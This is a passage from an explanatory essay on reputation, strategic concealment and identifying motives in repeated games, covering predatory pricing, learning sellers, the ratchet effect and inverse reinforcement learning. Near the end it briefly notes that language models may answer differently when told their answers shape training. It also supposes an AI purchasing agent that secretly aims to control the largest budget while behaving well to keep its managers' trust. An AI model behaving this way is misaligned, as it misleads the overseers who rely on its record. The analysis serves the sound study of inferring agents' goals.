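For μ = 0.01 and π = 0.5, this is 6.64, which rounds down to six periods. They need not come first or be consecutive, and could be scattered over many years.

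The bound on doubt leads to a bound on earnings. If u* is the payoff from a believed commitment, u_min the worst payoff from keeping to it, and k the largest number of doubtful periods, the player's average payoff is at least

δᵏu* + (1 − δᵏ)u_min.

For the baker, u* = 2, u_min = −1 and k = 6, so the lower bound is about 0.59 points a day at δ = 0.9 and 1.82 at δ = 0.99. No equilibrium can give an uncommitted baker less than this, because the baker can secure it by acting as a committed one would. Without the 1% doubt, there would be an equilibrium in which the baker always used cheap flour and nobody ever came.

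Milgrom and Roberts had derived a similar limit for the chain store. In one of their examples, every rival earns at least three-quarters as much by staying out as it would by sharing the market. If rivals initially believe there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain always fights, and it does always fight, at most four ever enter, however many towns there are. If they initially put the chance at one in a billion, the limit is 14.

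However, the others must be able to see what the player would have done. If the inspector had to buy a loaf to test the flour and nobody visited the shop, a careful baker would look the same as a careless one. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs changing when players move in turn, because different strategies may then produce the same observations. The game must also last long enough. A baker who goes bankrupt on the fourth bad day gets no benefit from the limit of six. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that may end permanently after any period, and finds that the rule for ending them can upset the usual predictions.

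### When strangers see the record

The baker's customers read the reports to protect themselves, but some audiences reward or punish at their own expense. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, define indirect reciprocity as rewarding or punishing someone for how that person treated a third party. They expect it to matter most in medium-sized groups, such as small towns and business networks. In smaller groups, people meet often enough to repay one another directly, and in larger ones, news of what someone did is often too garbled to be useful.

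In their game, a donor can give up 6 points to give a randomly chosen recipient 15. The recipient can't reciprocate, so helping is dominated in a single encounter. But each player has a score based on their last five decisions as a donor, and future donors may see it. Players are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so one act of help stays on the record for about five later turns as a recipient. Helping is therefore worthwhile if it raises the donor's chance of being helped on each of those turns by at least 6/(5 × 15), or eight percentage points.

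It's less clear why future donors should care about the score. A donor who refuses to help a miser damages its own record, because a score that only counts refusals doesn't show whom the donor refused. Engelmann and Fischbacher describe a dispute over this. Nowak and Sigmund simulated an evolving population and found that players who helped only those with good records eventually took over. Leimar and Hammerstein replied that the simulation had left out a more successful strategy, in which donors ignore the recipient's record and help only when their own record needs improving.

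If everyone adopted that strategy, a good record would bring no help, and nobody would have a reason to maintain one. So reputation building seems to need some people who reward good records for reasons other than their own reputation. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, some donors rewarded good records even when nobody would see their own score, though donors with visible scores helped more than twice as often.

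A player can also show an audience that it is trustworthy by making a sacrifice that is worthwhile only for a trustworthy player. Suppose that partners in the prisoner's dilemma will play Grim with anyone who has publicly given up c points, and will defect against everyone else. A player with δ = 0.9 expects 30 points from lasting cooperation and 10 from joint defection, so it would give up as much as 20 points to be trusted. A player with δ = 0.25 would exploit a trusting partner at once and earn about 5.3 points instead of 1.3, so it would give up no more than 4. If c is between 4 and 20, only the first player will make the sacrifice.

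If c is 10, for example, only the patient player will take the costly action. An onlooker who sees it learns that this player is patient, but would be wrong to infer kindness, since neither player in the example cares about anyone else's points. If c falls below 4, both players take the action and the onlooker learns nothing. In the chain-store game, a weak chain can imitate a strong one early on because a fight costs little compared with the profits at stake in the remaining towns.

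### Predatory pricing and recoupment

Courts have to interpret costly actions of this kind when a large firm is accused of predatory pricing, which means taking losses to drive out or keep out competitors. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the US Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show that the firm had priced below an appropriate measure of cost and had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses later. The second requirement, which lawyers call the recoupment test, is in effect a test of whether the loss could have been an investment. In *France Télécom v Commission* (2009), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that a finding of predatory pricing doesn't require proof that the firm could recoup its losses.

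Many economists have doubted that such an investment could ever pay. Milgrom and Roberts summarise the argument of John McGee, the best-known sceptic. Predation is expensive for the predator, and a rival who understands that the low prices are temporary can wait for them to end. Even if the rival leaves, the predator has to raise its prices to profit, and the higher prices attract new competitors. There are also cheaper or more reliable ways to get a monopoly. On this view, a price cut that looks predatory is probably something else, such as ordinary competition.

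Milgrom and Roberts assume in their model that predation costs more than it earns in the market where it happens. They argue that the profit comes from other markets. Predation can be profitable even if the victim stays, as long as potential competitors elsewhere conclude that they would earn more by doing something else. Higher prices need not attract new competitors, because they have also seen the predation.

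How a court defines the market can therefore decide the case. In the 20-town example with μ = 0.01, suppose the first rival enters by mistake and the chain fights. The chain loses 1 point in that town and never recovers it there. But fighting preserves its reputation, so it has the next 13 towns to itself and earns 26 points there. If it had shared, all the later rivals would have entered and it would have earned nothing. A court that looked for recoupment only in the first town would find none and might conclude that the price cut was innocent or foolish.

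Milgrom and Roberts mention real cases that fit this account, though none is conclusive. Shipping companies in the early twentieth century used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, but Milgrom and Roberts admit that it is hard to tell whether any of them cut prices to deter later entrants. IBM seems to have worried that a mild response to firms selling compatible equipment would encourage more of them. When Procter & Gamble brought Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, fierce price wars broke out with Maxwell House, which may have been part of the reason Procter & Gamble stayed out of New York City.

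The reputation models show that predation can be rational, but not that it is common. A court can't tell how common it is by counting price wars, because there are few of them when deterrence succeeds. A market without price wars might be one where potential competitors fear the incumbent, or one that nobody wants to enter. For antitrust policy, Milgrom and Roberts conclude only that courts shouldn't dismiss an accusation of predation as implausible when a firm operates in several markets that potential competitors would regard as similar. A court would then need evidence that those competitors knew about the price war, and that the firm had enough business left to protect when it started the war.

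## Holding back when others will learn from the choice

A weak chain store fights a price war so that later rivals will think it is strong. A buyer, by contrast, can gain by appearing to value an item less than they do. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a buyer and the seller asks 8. Buying earns 2 and refusing earns nothing, so refusal is strictly dominated in a single round. But suppose the seller will ask 5 next time if the buyer refuses, and 8 again if the buyer accepts. Refusing then loses 2 today and gains 3 in the next round, when the buyer earns 5 instead of 2. The buyer does better by refusing when 3δ > 2, or δ > 2/3, where δ is the buyer's discount factor.

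This sum includes only one later sale. If the seller keeps the price at 5 from then on, the buyer gains 3 in every later round, and refusing is worthwhile when 3δ/(1 − δ) > 2, or δ > 0.4. At δ = 0.9, a lasting cut to 5 is worth 27 points, so refusing makes sense even if it has only an 8% chance of causing the cut.

As in the chain-store game, refusing works only if the other side is unsure whom it faces. Some buyers refuse because the item is worth only 6 to them, and a buyer who values it at 10 gains if the seller mistakes him for one of them. An onlooker who takes the refusal at face value will conclude that the item is worth less than 8 to this buyer, which is what the buyer wants the seller to think.

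### Sellers that learn from their customers

Websites sell advertising space through automated auctions, and sometimes only one advertiser bids. The seller then effectively sets a price, which the advertiser accepts or rejects. The same advertiser may want thousands of slots a day, so the seller can adjust its price based on earlier responses. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, asked how well a seller can set prices this way when the buyer knows the pricing rule.

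An obvious choice for the seller is a "no-regret" algorithm, which over many rounds earns nearly as much as the best single price would have earned, given how the buyer behaved. A buyer can exploit it by refusing every price above a very low one. The algorithm soon offers that low price in nearly every round, and the faster it learns, the sooner this happens. It still meets its guarantee, because the buyer would have refused any higher price.

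Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what it could have earned from a truthful buyer, who accepts any price up to the item's value. They call the difference strategic regret:

T · p* · Pr(v ≥ p*) − R.

T is the number of rounds, and v is the buyer's value, which may vary from round to round. p* is the best fixed price for a seller who knows how those values vary, and R is the seller's expected revenue from a buyer who maximises its total gain. If strategic regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

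Whether a seller can achieve this depends on the buyer's patience. Let T_δ = 1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(T−1) be the sum of the weights the buyer puts on the T rounds. If δ is below 1, this sum never exceeds 1/(1 − δ), however long the game lasts. If the buyer doesn't discount (δ = 1), it equals T.

For an impatient buyer whose value never changes, Amin and colleagues propose a simple algorithm that starts the price at the highest possible value, lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal and leaves it unchanged after each acceptance. If each cut is a fraction of about 1/√T, strategic regret is at most on the order of T_δ√T.

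Suppose the price is p and a refusal would lower it to βp. The buyer can accept now and earn v − p in every round, or refuse once more and earn v − βp in every round after this one. In a long game, the buyer refuses if δ(v − βp) > v − p. With cuts of the recommended size, the buyer ends up paying roughly these shares of its value:

| Buyer's δ | Game of 10,000 rounds | Game of 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
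| 0.9 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 9% | 50% |

The seller in effect protects itself by learning slowly. The cuts are about 1% each in the shorter game and 0.1% in the longer one, so another refusal gains the buyer less in the longer game.

If the buyer's value varies, the seller can first test every price on a list and then charge the one that earned the most for a while. A buyer who wants to distort the test has to refuse good offers while it lasts. Longer tests make the estimates more accurate and also require such a buyer to give up more good offers.

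However, no algorithm succeeds against a buyer who is patient enough. Amin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some pattern of buyer values makes strategic regret at least T_δ/12. If the buyer doesn't discount, the seller loses an average of at least one-twelfth of the highest possible value per round, however long the game lasts.

The proof relies on the fact that a buyer can act throughout as if it had a different value. The series of sales is therefore equivalent to a single sale in which the buyer states a value and the seller's rule determines the outcome. No such rule can collect nearly the full value from every buyer and still give each one a reason to state it truthfully. For buyers with a fixed value, later algorithms have much smaller losses, and *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) describes some whose strategic regret grows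 only as fast as log log T. The limit for patient buyers still holds, and the survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) restates it.

A buyer may also overpay on purpose. Amin and colleagues imagine a seller who charges the highest possible price once and, if the buyer pays it, gives the goods away free from then on. An observer who saw only the first sale would overestimate what the item was worth to the buyer.

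### The ratchet effect

Workers and firms can have a similar reason to perform below their capacity. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. A factory that beats this year's target earns a bonus but will probably face a harder target next year. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) defines the ratchet effect as the underproduction that results when firms try to avoid demanding targets.

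*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) explains why the temptation to hold back is hard to remove. It models a regulator and a firm over two periods. The firm's cost is β − e, where β is the project's cost without any special effort and e is the managers' effort to reduce it. The regulator sees the final cost but not β or e.

For example, suppose that effort e costs the managers e²/2, that β is 10, and that the firm keeps everything it saves in the first year. The managers do best to choose e = 1, which brings the cost down to 9. But if the regulator infers from this that β is 10, it will demand a cost of 9 again in the second year and pay only enough to cover the effort, so the firm will make no profit that year.

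The managers could instead pretend that β is 10.1 by letting the cost rise to 9.1. They keep 0.1 less in the first year but save 0.095 in effort, so they lose only 0.005. In the second year, the regulator asks for a cost of 9.1 and pays 0.5 for the full unit of effort it thinks they need. They need only 0.9 units, which cost them 0.405, so they make a profit of 0.095. The pretence is worthwhile at any δ above about 0.05. A smaller pretence would be worthwhile at an even lower δ, because the loss shrinks faster than the gain.

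Laffont and Tirole prove that when a firm's efficiency can lie anywhere in a range, no first-year contract makes every type of firm reveal it. A large bonus for low costs doesn't solve the problem, because a less efficient firm could work unusually hard for a year, collect the bonus and then quit. Freixas and colleagues consider only two possible levels of productivity and find that firms sometimes do reveal theirs. To get them to, the planner may have to start with a higher reward per unit of output than would be best in a one-year relationship.

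The ratchet effect would disappear if the regulator could commit to ignoring what it learned. In Laffont and Tirole's model, it would then offer the same contract in both years. But one government can't bind the next, and employers can't foresee every new task or technology when they write a contract. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

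Workers sometimes have the opposite incentive. Laffont and Tirole contrast their model, in which a worker may try to look inefficient, with one by Bengt Holmström, in which a worker tries to look efficient because employers compete for him and pay more for a good record. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) tested this difference in the laboratory in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*. They observed substantial ratchet effects, which nearly disappeared when they introduced competition in the labour market.

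People may take time to learn to hold back. *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems* (Cooper, 1999) reports experiments on the dealings between firms and planners in China. The experiments compared students with managers who knew the situation from their own work, ordinary payments with payments five times as large, and neutral instructions with ones that openly mentioned planners and managers. In theory, play should reach a pooling equilibrium, in which productive and unproductive firms choose the same output and the planner learns nothing from it. But play moved towards pooling only gradually and never fully reached it, and the pattern was similar in every version. An observer therefore can't assume that a firm producing at full capacity has no reason to hold back, because its managers may not have worked out that a good result will hurt them later.

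It is also unclear how much the ratchet effect matters for senior managers. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer argue that earlier tests could find the effect where there was none, because a higher target after a good year isn't necessarily harder to reach. The manager or the business may have improved. They therefore used annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to test whether good performance changed how difficult managers thought their targets were. Targets rose after good performance, but the data did not support the ratchet hypothesis.

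### Inefficiency that teaches

A person may also act inefficiently to help an observer learn. A cook who is teaching a beginner to prepare chicken might wash their hands much more conspicuously than when cooking alone. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce a model of teaching by demonstration. The learner assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task, and asks which goal would make the observed path most likely. The demonstrator anticipates this and favours paths that will lead the learner to infer the right goal.

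In one experiment, people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Stepping on a coloured tile either was safe or lost them 2 points, depending on which of three colours it was, and they knew which colours were safe. Of the 60 people recruited, some earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned whatever a second person won on a different grid after watching them. The first group took efficient routes. The second group made detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain white ones, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. Someone who didn't know about the second person might have thought they were lost or liked those colours.

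A learner can go wrong by assuming that a person is teaching when they aren't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and must infer from a person's route whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to use either surface, but a person who is teaching will always use the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls from one-half to one-third if the robot assumes the person is just walking, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching. A robot that assumes teaching will therefore be certain and wrong whenever grass is allowed and a person who isn't teaching takes the pavement.

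Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and the robot share the same payoff. A robot that takes a teacher's actions literally never does worse than one that treats an ordinary person's actions as lessons. They then applied both interpretations to the data from the coloured-tile experiment. Even for people who were trying to teach, the literal interpretation recovered the payoffs at least as accurately as the teaching one, though the difference in that group was not statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70% of that group better than the literal model did.

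### An observer who will act on the choice

The seller, the regulator and the learner will each use what they observe in ways that affect the person they are watching. This makes each observer a player in the game, and the watched person's best action depends on what the observer will do next. An analyst who leaves the observer out of the model will mistake the refused offer for a sign of low value, the idle capacity for inefficiency, and the detour across the tiles for confusion.

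The error can go in either direction, so the analyst can't fix it with a standard correction. A buyer who expects a lower price after refusing will understate the item's value, while Holmström's worker will exaggerate their ability in order to impress other employers. Language models may also answer differently when told that their answers will shape their later training.

An observer can get honest answers by not acting on them. Amin and colleagues consider a seller who sets every price at random, regardless of past answers. The buyer has no reason to mislead this seller, who will soon have a good estimate of the buyer's values. But if the seller starts using that estimate to set prices, a patient buyer will answer differently.

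Some records contain rounds in which the observer has already decided what to do next. In Amin and colleagues' model, once the seller has finished a test and fixed its price, the buyer's answers no longer affect later prices, so the buyer accepts whenever the price is below the item's value. Those answers are honest but not very informative, because each one shows only whether the value was above or below a single price. The buyer must know that the test is over, because if it thinks the seller is still learning, it still has a reason to refuse prices below the item's value.

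## Why one choice fits several motives

Different motives can produce exactly the same moves, so an observer can fail to find a player's motive even when the observer takes no part in the game and their conclusions don't affect the player. Economists call this a failure of identification, which means that even unlimited data of the same kind could not separate one explanation from another.

### Altruism and patience

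With the usual payoffs, a player who adds α times the partner's points to its own cooperates in a single encounter, whatever the partner does, if α is at least two-thirds. If the partner is sure to defect, α need only be at least one-quarter, because cooperating is then worth 5α and defecting is worth 1 + α.

A second player cares only about its own points but has a δ of at least 0.5 and a partner who plays Grim. It also cooperates in every round. If the first player has a Grim partner too, the two records are identical, and more rounds would not help an observer tell the players apart.

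Most players probably have some concern for the partner and some patience. Steady cooperation with a Grim partner is worth 3 + 3α a round to such a player. Defecting is worth 5 now and, in each later round, the larger of 1 + α and 5α. Cooperating is at least as good when

3 + 3α ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ × max(1 + α, 5α).

This gives a different threshold for each degree of altruism:

| Weight α on the partner's points | Lowest δ at which the player cooperates with a Grim partner |
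|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.67 | 0 |

If an experimenter sets δ at 0.9 and the player always cooperates, any weight of zero or more fits the record, so it can't be used to tell how much the player cares. If δ is 0.2, the same record implies a weight of at least one-half, provided the player understood the game.

The selfish player and the altruist with α above two-thirds behave differently in three situations:

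- **After a defection.** If the partner starts to defect for good, the altruist goes on cooperating, while the selfish player defects.
- **In a known last round.** The altruist cooperates, and the selfish player defects because it has nothing left to protect.
- **When nobody can find out.** If neither the partner nor anyone else will learn what the player did, the selfish player defects and the altruist doesn't.

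Each of these comparisons can mislead. Some people care about a partner only while the partner treats them well. They punish a defection for its own sake, and afterwards look just like a selfish player using Grim. A selfish player who wrongly believes someone is watching looks like an altruist.

### How much one move reveals

Bayes' rule shows how much an observer should learn from a move. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that a player is selfish or other-regarding, and that both types cooperate 90% of the time in the middle of a long game. After the player cooperates, the probability that it is other-regarding is

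0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 1/2.

The observer has learned nothing and would learn nothing from fifty more such rounds. Now suppose the experimenter announces the last round, in which other-regarding players cooperate 80% of the time and selfish ones 10%. If the player cooperates, the probability that it is other-regarding rises from 1/2 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 8/9. If it defects, the probability falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 2/11.

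A small difference in cooperation rates in the middle of the game would give an observer little information per round. If selfish players cooperated 88% of the time there rather than 90%, the observer would need 93 cooperative rounds in a row to learn as much as from one cooperative last round. The observer would also need to know both rates almost exactly, since an error of two percentage points could eliminate the difference.

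The answer of 8/9 depends on the starting odds. If only one player in ten is other-regarding, one cooperative last round raises the probability to 47%. The answer also depends on having listed every plausible type. Suppose a third of players are other-regarding, a third are selfish, and a third are selfish but missed the announcement and still cooperate 90% of the time. Then a player who cooperates in the last round has a 44% chance of being other-regarding and a 50% chance of being a selfish player who didn't know the game was ending.

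### Reading goals from choices

These calculations assume how often each type cooperates. An observer might try to avoid this assumption by inferring a player's goals directly from its choices, an approach economists call revealed preference. Binmore, who holds that payoffs record choices, separates modelling a game, which means writing down the payoffs, from analysing it, which means working out what players with those payoffs will do. Lehtinen points out that if the payoffs came from the players' moves in the same game, there would be nothing left to analyse. An analyst who explains a cooperative move by raising the payoff for cooperating until it is the highest has only redescribed the move.

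Lehtinen also notes that an observer sees only the moves the players actually make, so a record of unbroken cooperation can't show how a player would treat a defector. Binmore proposes asking what the player would do if it already knew the partner's move. But in a prisoner's dilemma nobody knows the partner's move, and Lehtinen replies that the question changes the game.

Computer scientists face a similar task in inverse reinforcement learning, where they infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. This set always contains more than one function. For example, if every reward is zero, all behaviour is optimal, including the behaviour observed.

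Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which outcomes the agent prefers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) follows earlier work by Amin and Singh in distinguishing this kind of ambiguity from the kind an observer can remove by watching the agent act optimally in enough different environments. The confusion between altruism and patience can be removed this way, because an observer who also watches the player at δ = 0 will see a selfish player defect.

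### How much the future matters to the player

Outside a laboratory, the observer usually doesn't know how much weight the player gives to the future. Suppose a player cooperates 90% of the time in the first of two rounds. In the standard statistical model, passing whims push the player one way or the other on each occasion, and a rate of 90% implies that, leaving the whims aside, cooperating is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than defecting. Part of this advantage is u, which is what the player gains or loses at once by cooperating. The rest is δW, where W is the amount that cooperating now adds to the value of the second round. If the observer has worked out that W = 4, then

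u + 4δ = 2.2.

At δ = 0.9, u is −1.4, so the player dislikes cooperating but does it for the sake of the next round. At δ = 0, u is 2.2, so the player enjoys cooperating and ignores the next round. Every δ in between also has a u that fits equally well.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, prove in general that different payoffs can explain the same choices. If the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the whims and the payoffs from one reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the choices. If the analyst fixes them differently, another set fits just as well. Magnac and Thesmar credit Rust (1994) with the first general statement that such models are not identified, and cite Manski's proof that every model of a forward-looking agent has an equivalent in which the agent ignores the future. The moves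 of any patient player who cooperates for future gain could therefore also come from a player who ignores the future and enjoys cooperating.

Most empirical studies assume a value for the discount factor. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, report that the usual choice is an annual factor between 0.9 and 0.99, although several studies that estimated it found values below 0.9. An analyst who assumes people are more patient than they are will interpret some choices as investments when they are not.

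A better remedy is to find something that changes the player's future payoffs but not its present ones. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes such variation as having some power to identify the discount factor. Suppose the observer finds a second situation in which cooperating has the same immediate payoff but adds only 1 unit to the value of the next round. If the player cooperates half the time there, then u + δ = 0. Combining this with the first equation gives δ ≈ 0.73 and u ≈ −0.73, so the player is fairly patient and cooperates despite an immediate loss. If the player still cooperates 90% of the time, then δ = 0 and u = 2.2, so it gives no weight to the next round and cooperates because it likes to.

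Such situations also arise naturally. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) discusses patients with American drug insurance who paid a quarter of the cost of their drugs until the year's total reached $2,510, and the full cost after that. A patient who looks ahead cuts back before reaching the limit, even though the current price hasn't changed yet, while one who ignores the future cuts back only on reaching it.

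But Abbring and Daljord prove that such a comparison doesn't always give a single answer. The two equations above have one solution because the game has only two rounds and W does not depend on δ. In a game without a fixed end, W does depend on δ. In one of their examples, the same choices fit discount factors of both 0.34 and 0.95. An impatient player who expects a large difference in future payoffs can make the same choices as a patient player who expects a small one.

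Further data or assumptions can narrow the answer:

- **A final period.** Abbring and Daljord cite a study of mobile-phone plans that starts with the last period, when customers have nothing to look ahead to and their choices show only their immediate preferences. The period before then shows how much they care about the next one.
- **A formula for payoffs.** Komarova and colleagues (2018), in *Joint analysis of the discount factor*, recover the discount factor without any such comparison, but they have to assume the general form of the payoff function.
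- **The shape of payoffs.** Hao and colleagues use weaker assumptions, for example that a payoff always rises with some quantity, or rises by less and less.
- **No direct effect of past moves.** For games between firms, Hao and colleagues also consider the assumption that what rivals did last period has no direct effect on a firm's payoff now.

The assumption that past play doesn't change today's payoffs may be reasonable for firms, but it would be a poor assumption for people in a prisoner's dilemma. A person who enjoys punishing a defector gets a different payoff today because of what their partner did yesterday. An analyst who rules out that effect rejects one of the competing explanations before looking at the data.

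Some people also give extra weight to the present, in addition to ordinary discounting. In Richard Thaler's example, they prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that models of such people have the same identification problem. Comparisons like those above usually identify both the extra weight and the ordinary discount factor in principle, but in practice they give a precise estimate only of the product of the two. An observer may therefore learn how strongly a player prefers this round to the next without learning whether the player would plan patiently for more distant rounds.

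All these methods also need the analyst to know what the player expects. Magnac and Thesmar assume that agents correctly judge how likely future events are. If a player wrongly thinks the game is about to end, an analyst who makes that assumption will mistake the error for impatience.

### Separating goals from mistakes

So far the player has always served its own goals well, apart from an occasional whim. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

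Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Suppose a player cooperates with a Grim partner at δ = 0.9. It might be any of these:

- a player that wants points and plans well
- a player that never looks ahead but finds each move it makes rewarding in itself
- a player that has no goals at all and acts from fixed habits
- a player that wants as few points as possible and always picks the worst plan for getting what it wants.

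Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows exactly what it would do in every situation. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. A short program can turn a full description of the agent's behaviour into the second or third explanation, so both are about as simple as any explanation could be. The fourth is the first with both the goal and the planner reversed, which adds almost nothing to its length.

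These results hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also offer only informal arguments that the true account of a person is much more complex than the empty ones. One argument is that the true account would have to spell out every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

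They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what goals an agent is likely to have and what counts as a mistake. People clearly share some of these assumptions, because they often agree when they judge one another's motives. Nobody would seriously suggest that a successful shopkeeper was trying to go bankrupt and failing, but people dismiss that idea because of what they know about people in general, not because of the shop's accounts. An observer has less of this knowledge about an unfamiliar machine, which may not have human goals or make human mistakes.

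### Players whose choices go together

A player who is not altruistic and expects no future rounds may still cooperate if it believes that its partner will probably make the same choice as it does. Joint cooperation then looks more likely if the player cooperates, and joint defection looks more likely if it defects.

Daley and Sadowski (2014), in *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking*, turn this idea into a model. The player thinks there is a probability m that the partner's move will match its own. Otherwise, the partner chooses independently and defects with probability P. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating is worth

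3m + (1 − m) × 3(1 − P),

and defecting is worth

m + (1 − m) × [P + 5(1 − P)].

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when m ≥ (2 − P)/(4 − P). This threshold is one-half if the player expects an independent partner to cooperate and one-third if it expects an independent partner to defect, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

Daley and Sadowski support the model with an experiment by Shafir and Tversky. When two people chose at the same time, 37% cooperated. Among players who first learned that their partner had cooperated, only about 15% cooperated, and almost nobody did after learning that their partner had defected. Someone who would defect in both cases has no reason to cooperate merely because they don't know which case they are in. Reciprocity can't explain this result, since a player who wants to return a favour should cooperate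 most readily when they know they have received one. The result does fit a player who thinks their choice influences their partner's, because that player has no reason to cooperate once the partner's move is final.

The experiment also supports Lehtinen's objection to Binmore, because people's answers to "what would you do if you knew?" did not match what they did when they didn't know. It doesn't prove that they believed in a link between the two choices, since some may not have thought through both cases.

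Daley and Sadowski treat this way of thinking as an error, since neither player can affect the other. Evidential decision theorists defend a similar argument. They judge an action by what it is evidence for, and argue that if two people think alike, one's decision to cooperate is good evidence that the other will too. Causal decision theorists reply that only an action's effects matter, and that cooperating has no effect on a partner who chooses separately.

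With computer programs, however, the link can be real. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes a game in which two owners each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma. A program that cooperates gives the other side 3 points, and one that defects gives its own side 1. Each owner chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the difference it observes between the two programs is at most that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

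If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate and each owner gets 3 points. Suppose one owner lowers the threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. That owner's program then cooperates 80% of the time, but the other program detects the gap and cooperates only 90% of the time. The first owner's average payoff falls to 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9 points. Neither owner gains by changing the threshold, even though cooperation is strictly dominated once the programs are running. In other equilibria, both programs always defect.

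The last-round test can't detect a player who relies on a link between its own choice and its partner's. Such a player cooperates in the last round, so an observer who considers only selfish and other-regarding types will probably call it other-regarding. A better test is to tell the player that its partner has already cooperated. An altruist with α above two-thirds will still cooperate, while a player who was relying on the link will defect and take the 5 points.

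### Two errors about incentives

Because many motives fit the same move, an analyst can easily accept any explanation that makes the player look sensible. Under the folk theorem, patient players can sustain many patterns of play, including very unequal ones, so an analyst who sees an agent lose points to an uncooperative partner can always suggest that it is accepting losses now for later gains.

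However, the theorem only shows that such an equilibrium exists, not that the players are in one. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, strategies from different equilibria typically fail to cooperate with each other. The theorem also excludes some behaviour. A player who cooperates forever with a constant defector averages 0 points, which is below the minimax payoff of 1, so no value of δ makes this an equilibrium.

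Anyone who explains a choice by future incentives should therefore specify who will respond, how they will find out and how much the player expects to gain. Suppose an agent cooperates for ten rounds with a partner who defects each time, and its developer calls this an investment. The agent has given up 10 points. Joint cooperation yields 2 points a round more than joint defection, so the agent needs at least five rounds of it to recover the loss, and more if it discounts the future. If only three rounds remain and nobody else is watching, the developer's explanation is wrong, unless the agent believed that more rounds remained or that others were watching.

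Explanations based on linked choices need the same discipline. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves its own folk theorem, under which any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff can be supported by some measure of similarity. An analyst who can choose the measure after seeing the outcome can therefore justify nearly any outcome.

The other error is to treat an instrumental motive as proof of good goals. Suppose a company builds an AI agent to buy supplies cheaply, but the agent ends up aiming to control as large a budget as possible. If managers give bigger budgets to agents with good records, this agent will bargain hard and report its spending honestly, just as an agent with the intended goal would. An observer may correctly conclude that both agents are protecting their reputations and still not know either agent's goal.

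An instrumental motive doesn't show that an agent's goals are bad, because an agent with the goals the company wanted would also need its managers' trust. An agent can also have a misaligned goal without acting strategically. If it cared about the suppliers' profits for their own sake, it would pay them more than the company wanted.

A record of cooperation can also mislead an observer about what an agent will do when the temptation to defect is larger. In the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, a selfish player with a Grim partner expects 30 points from continued cooperation. If it defects, it gets the temptation payoff now and expects 9 points afterwards. It therefore refuses any one-off temptation below 21 points, such as 5, but accepts one of 25. An observer who has seen it refuse 5 points a thousand times can't tell it from a player who would refuse any amount.

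## Reconstructing the game as the agent saw it

Even when a record fits several motives, an analyst can rule some out by learning what the agent believed when it chose. The agent can't have been protecting its reputation if it thought nobody would ever find out, or investing in a relationship it expected to end that day.

The analyst needs to describe both the game the agent believed it was in, which helps explain its choice, and the game it was actually in, which shows whether the choice was a good one.

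### What to recover

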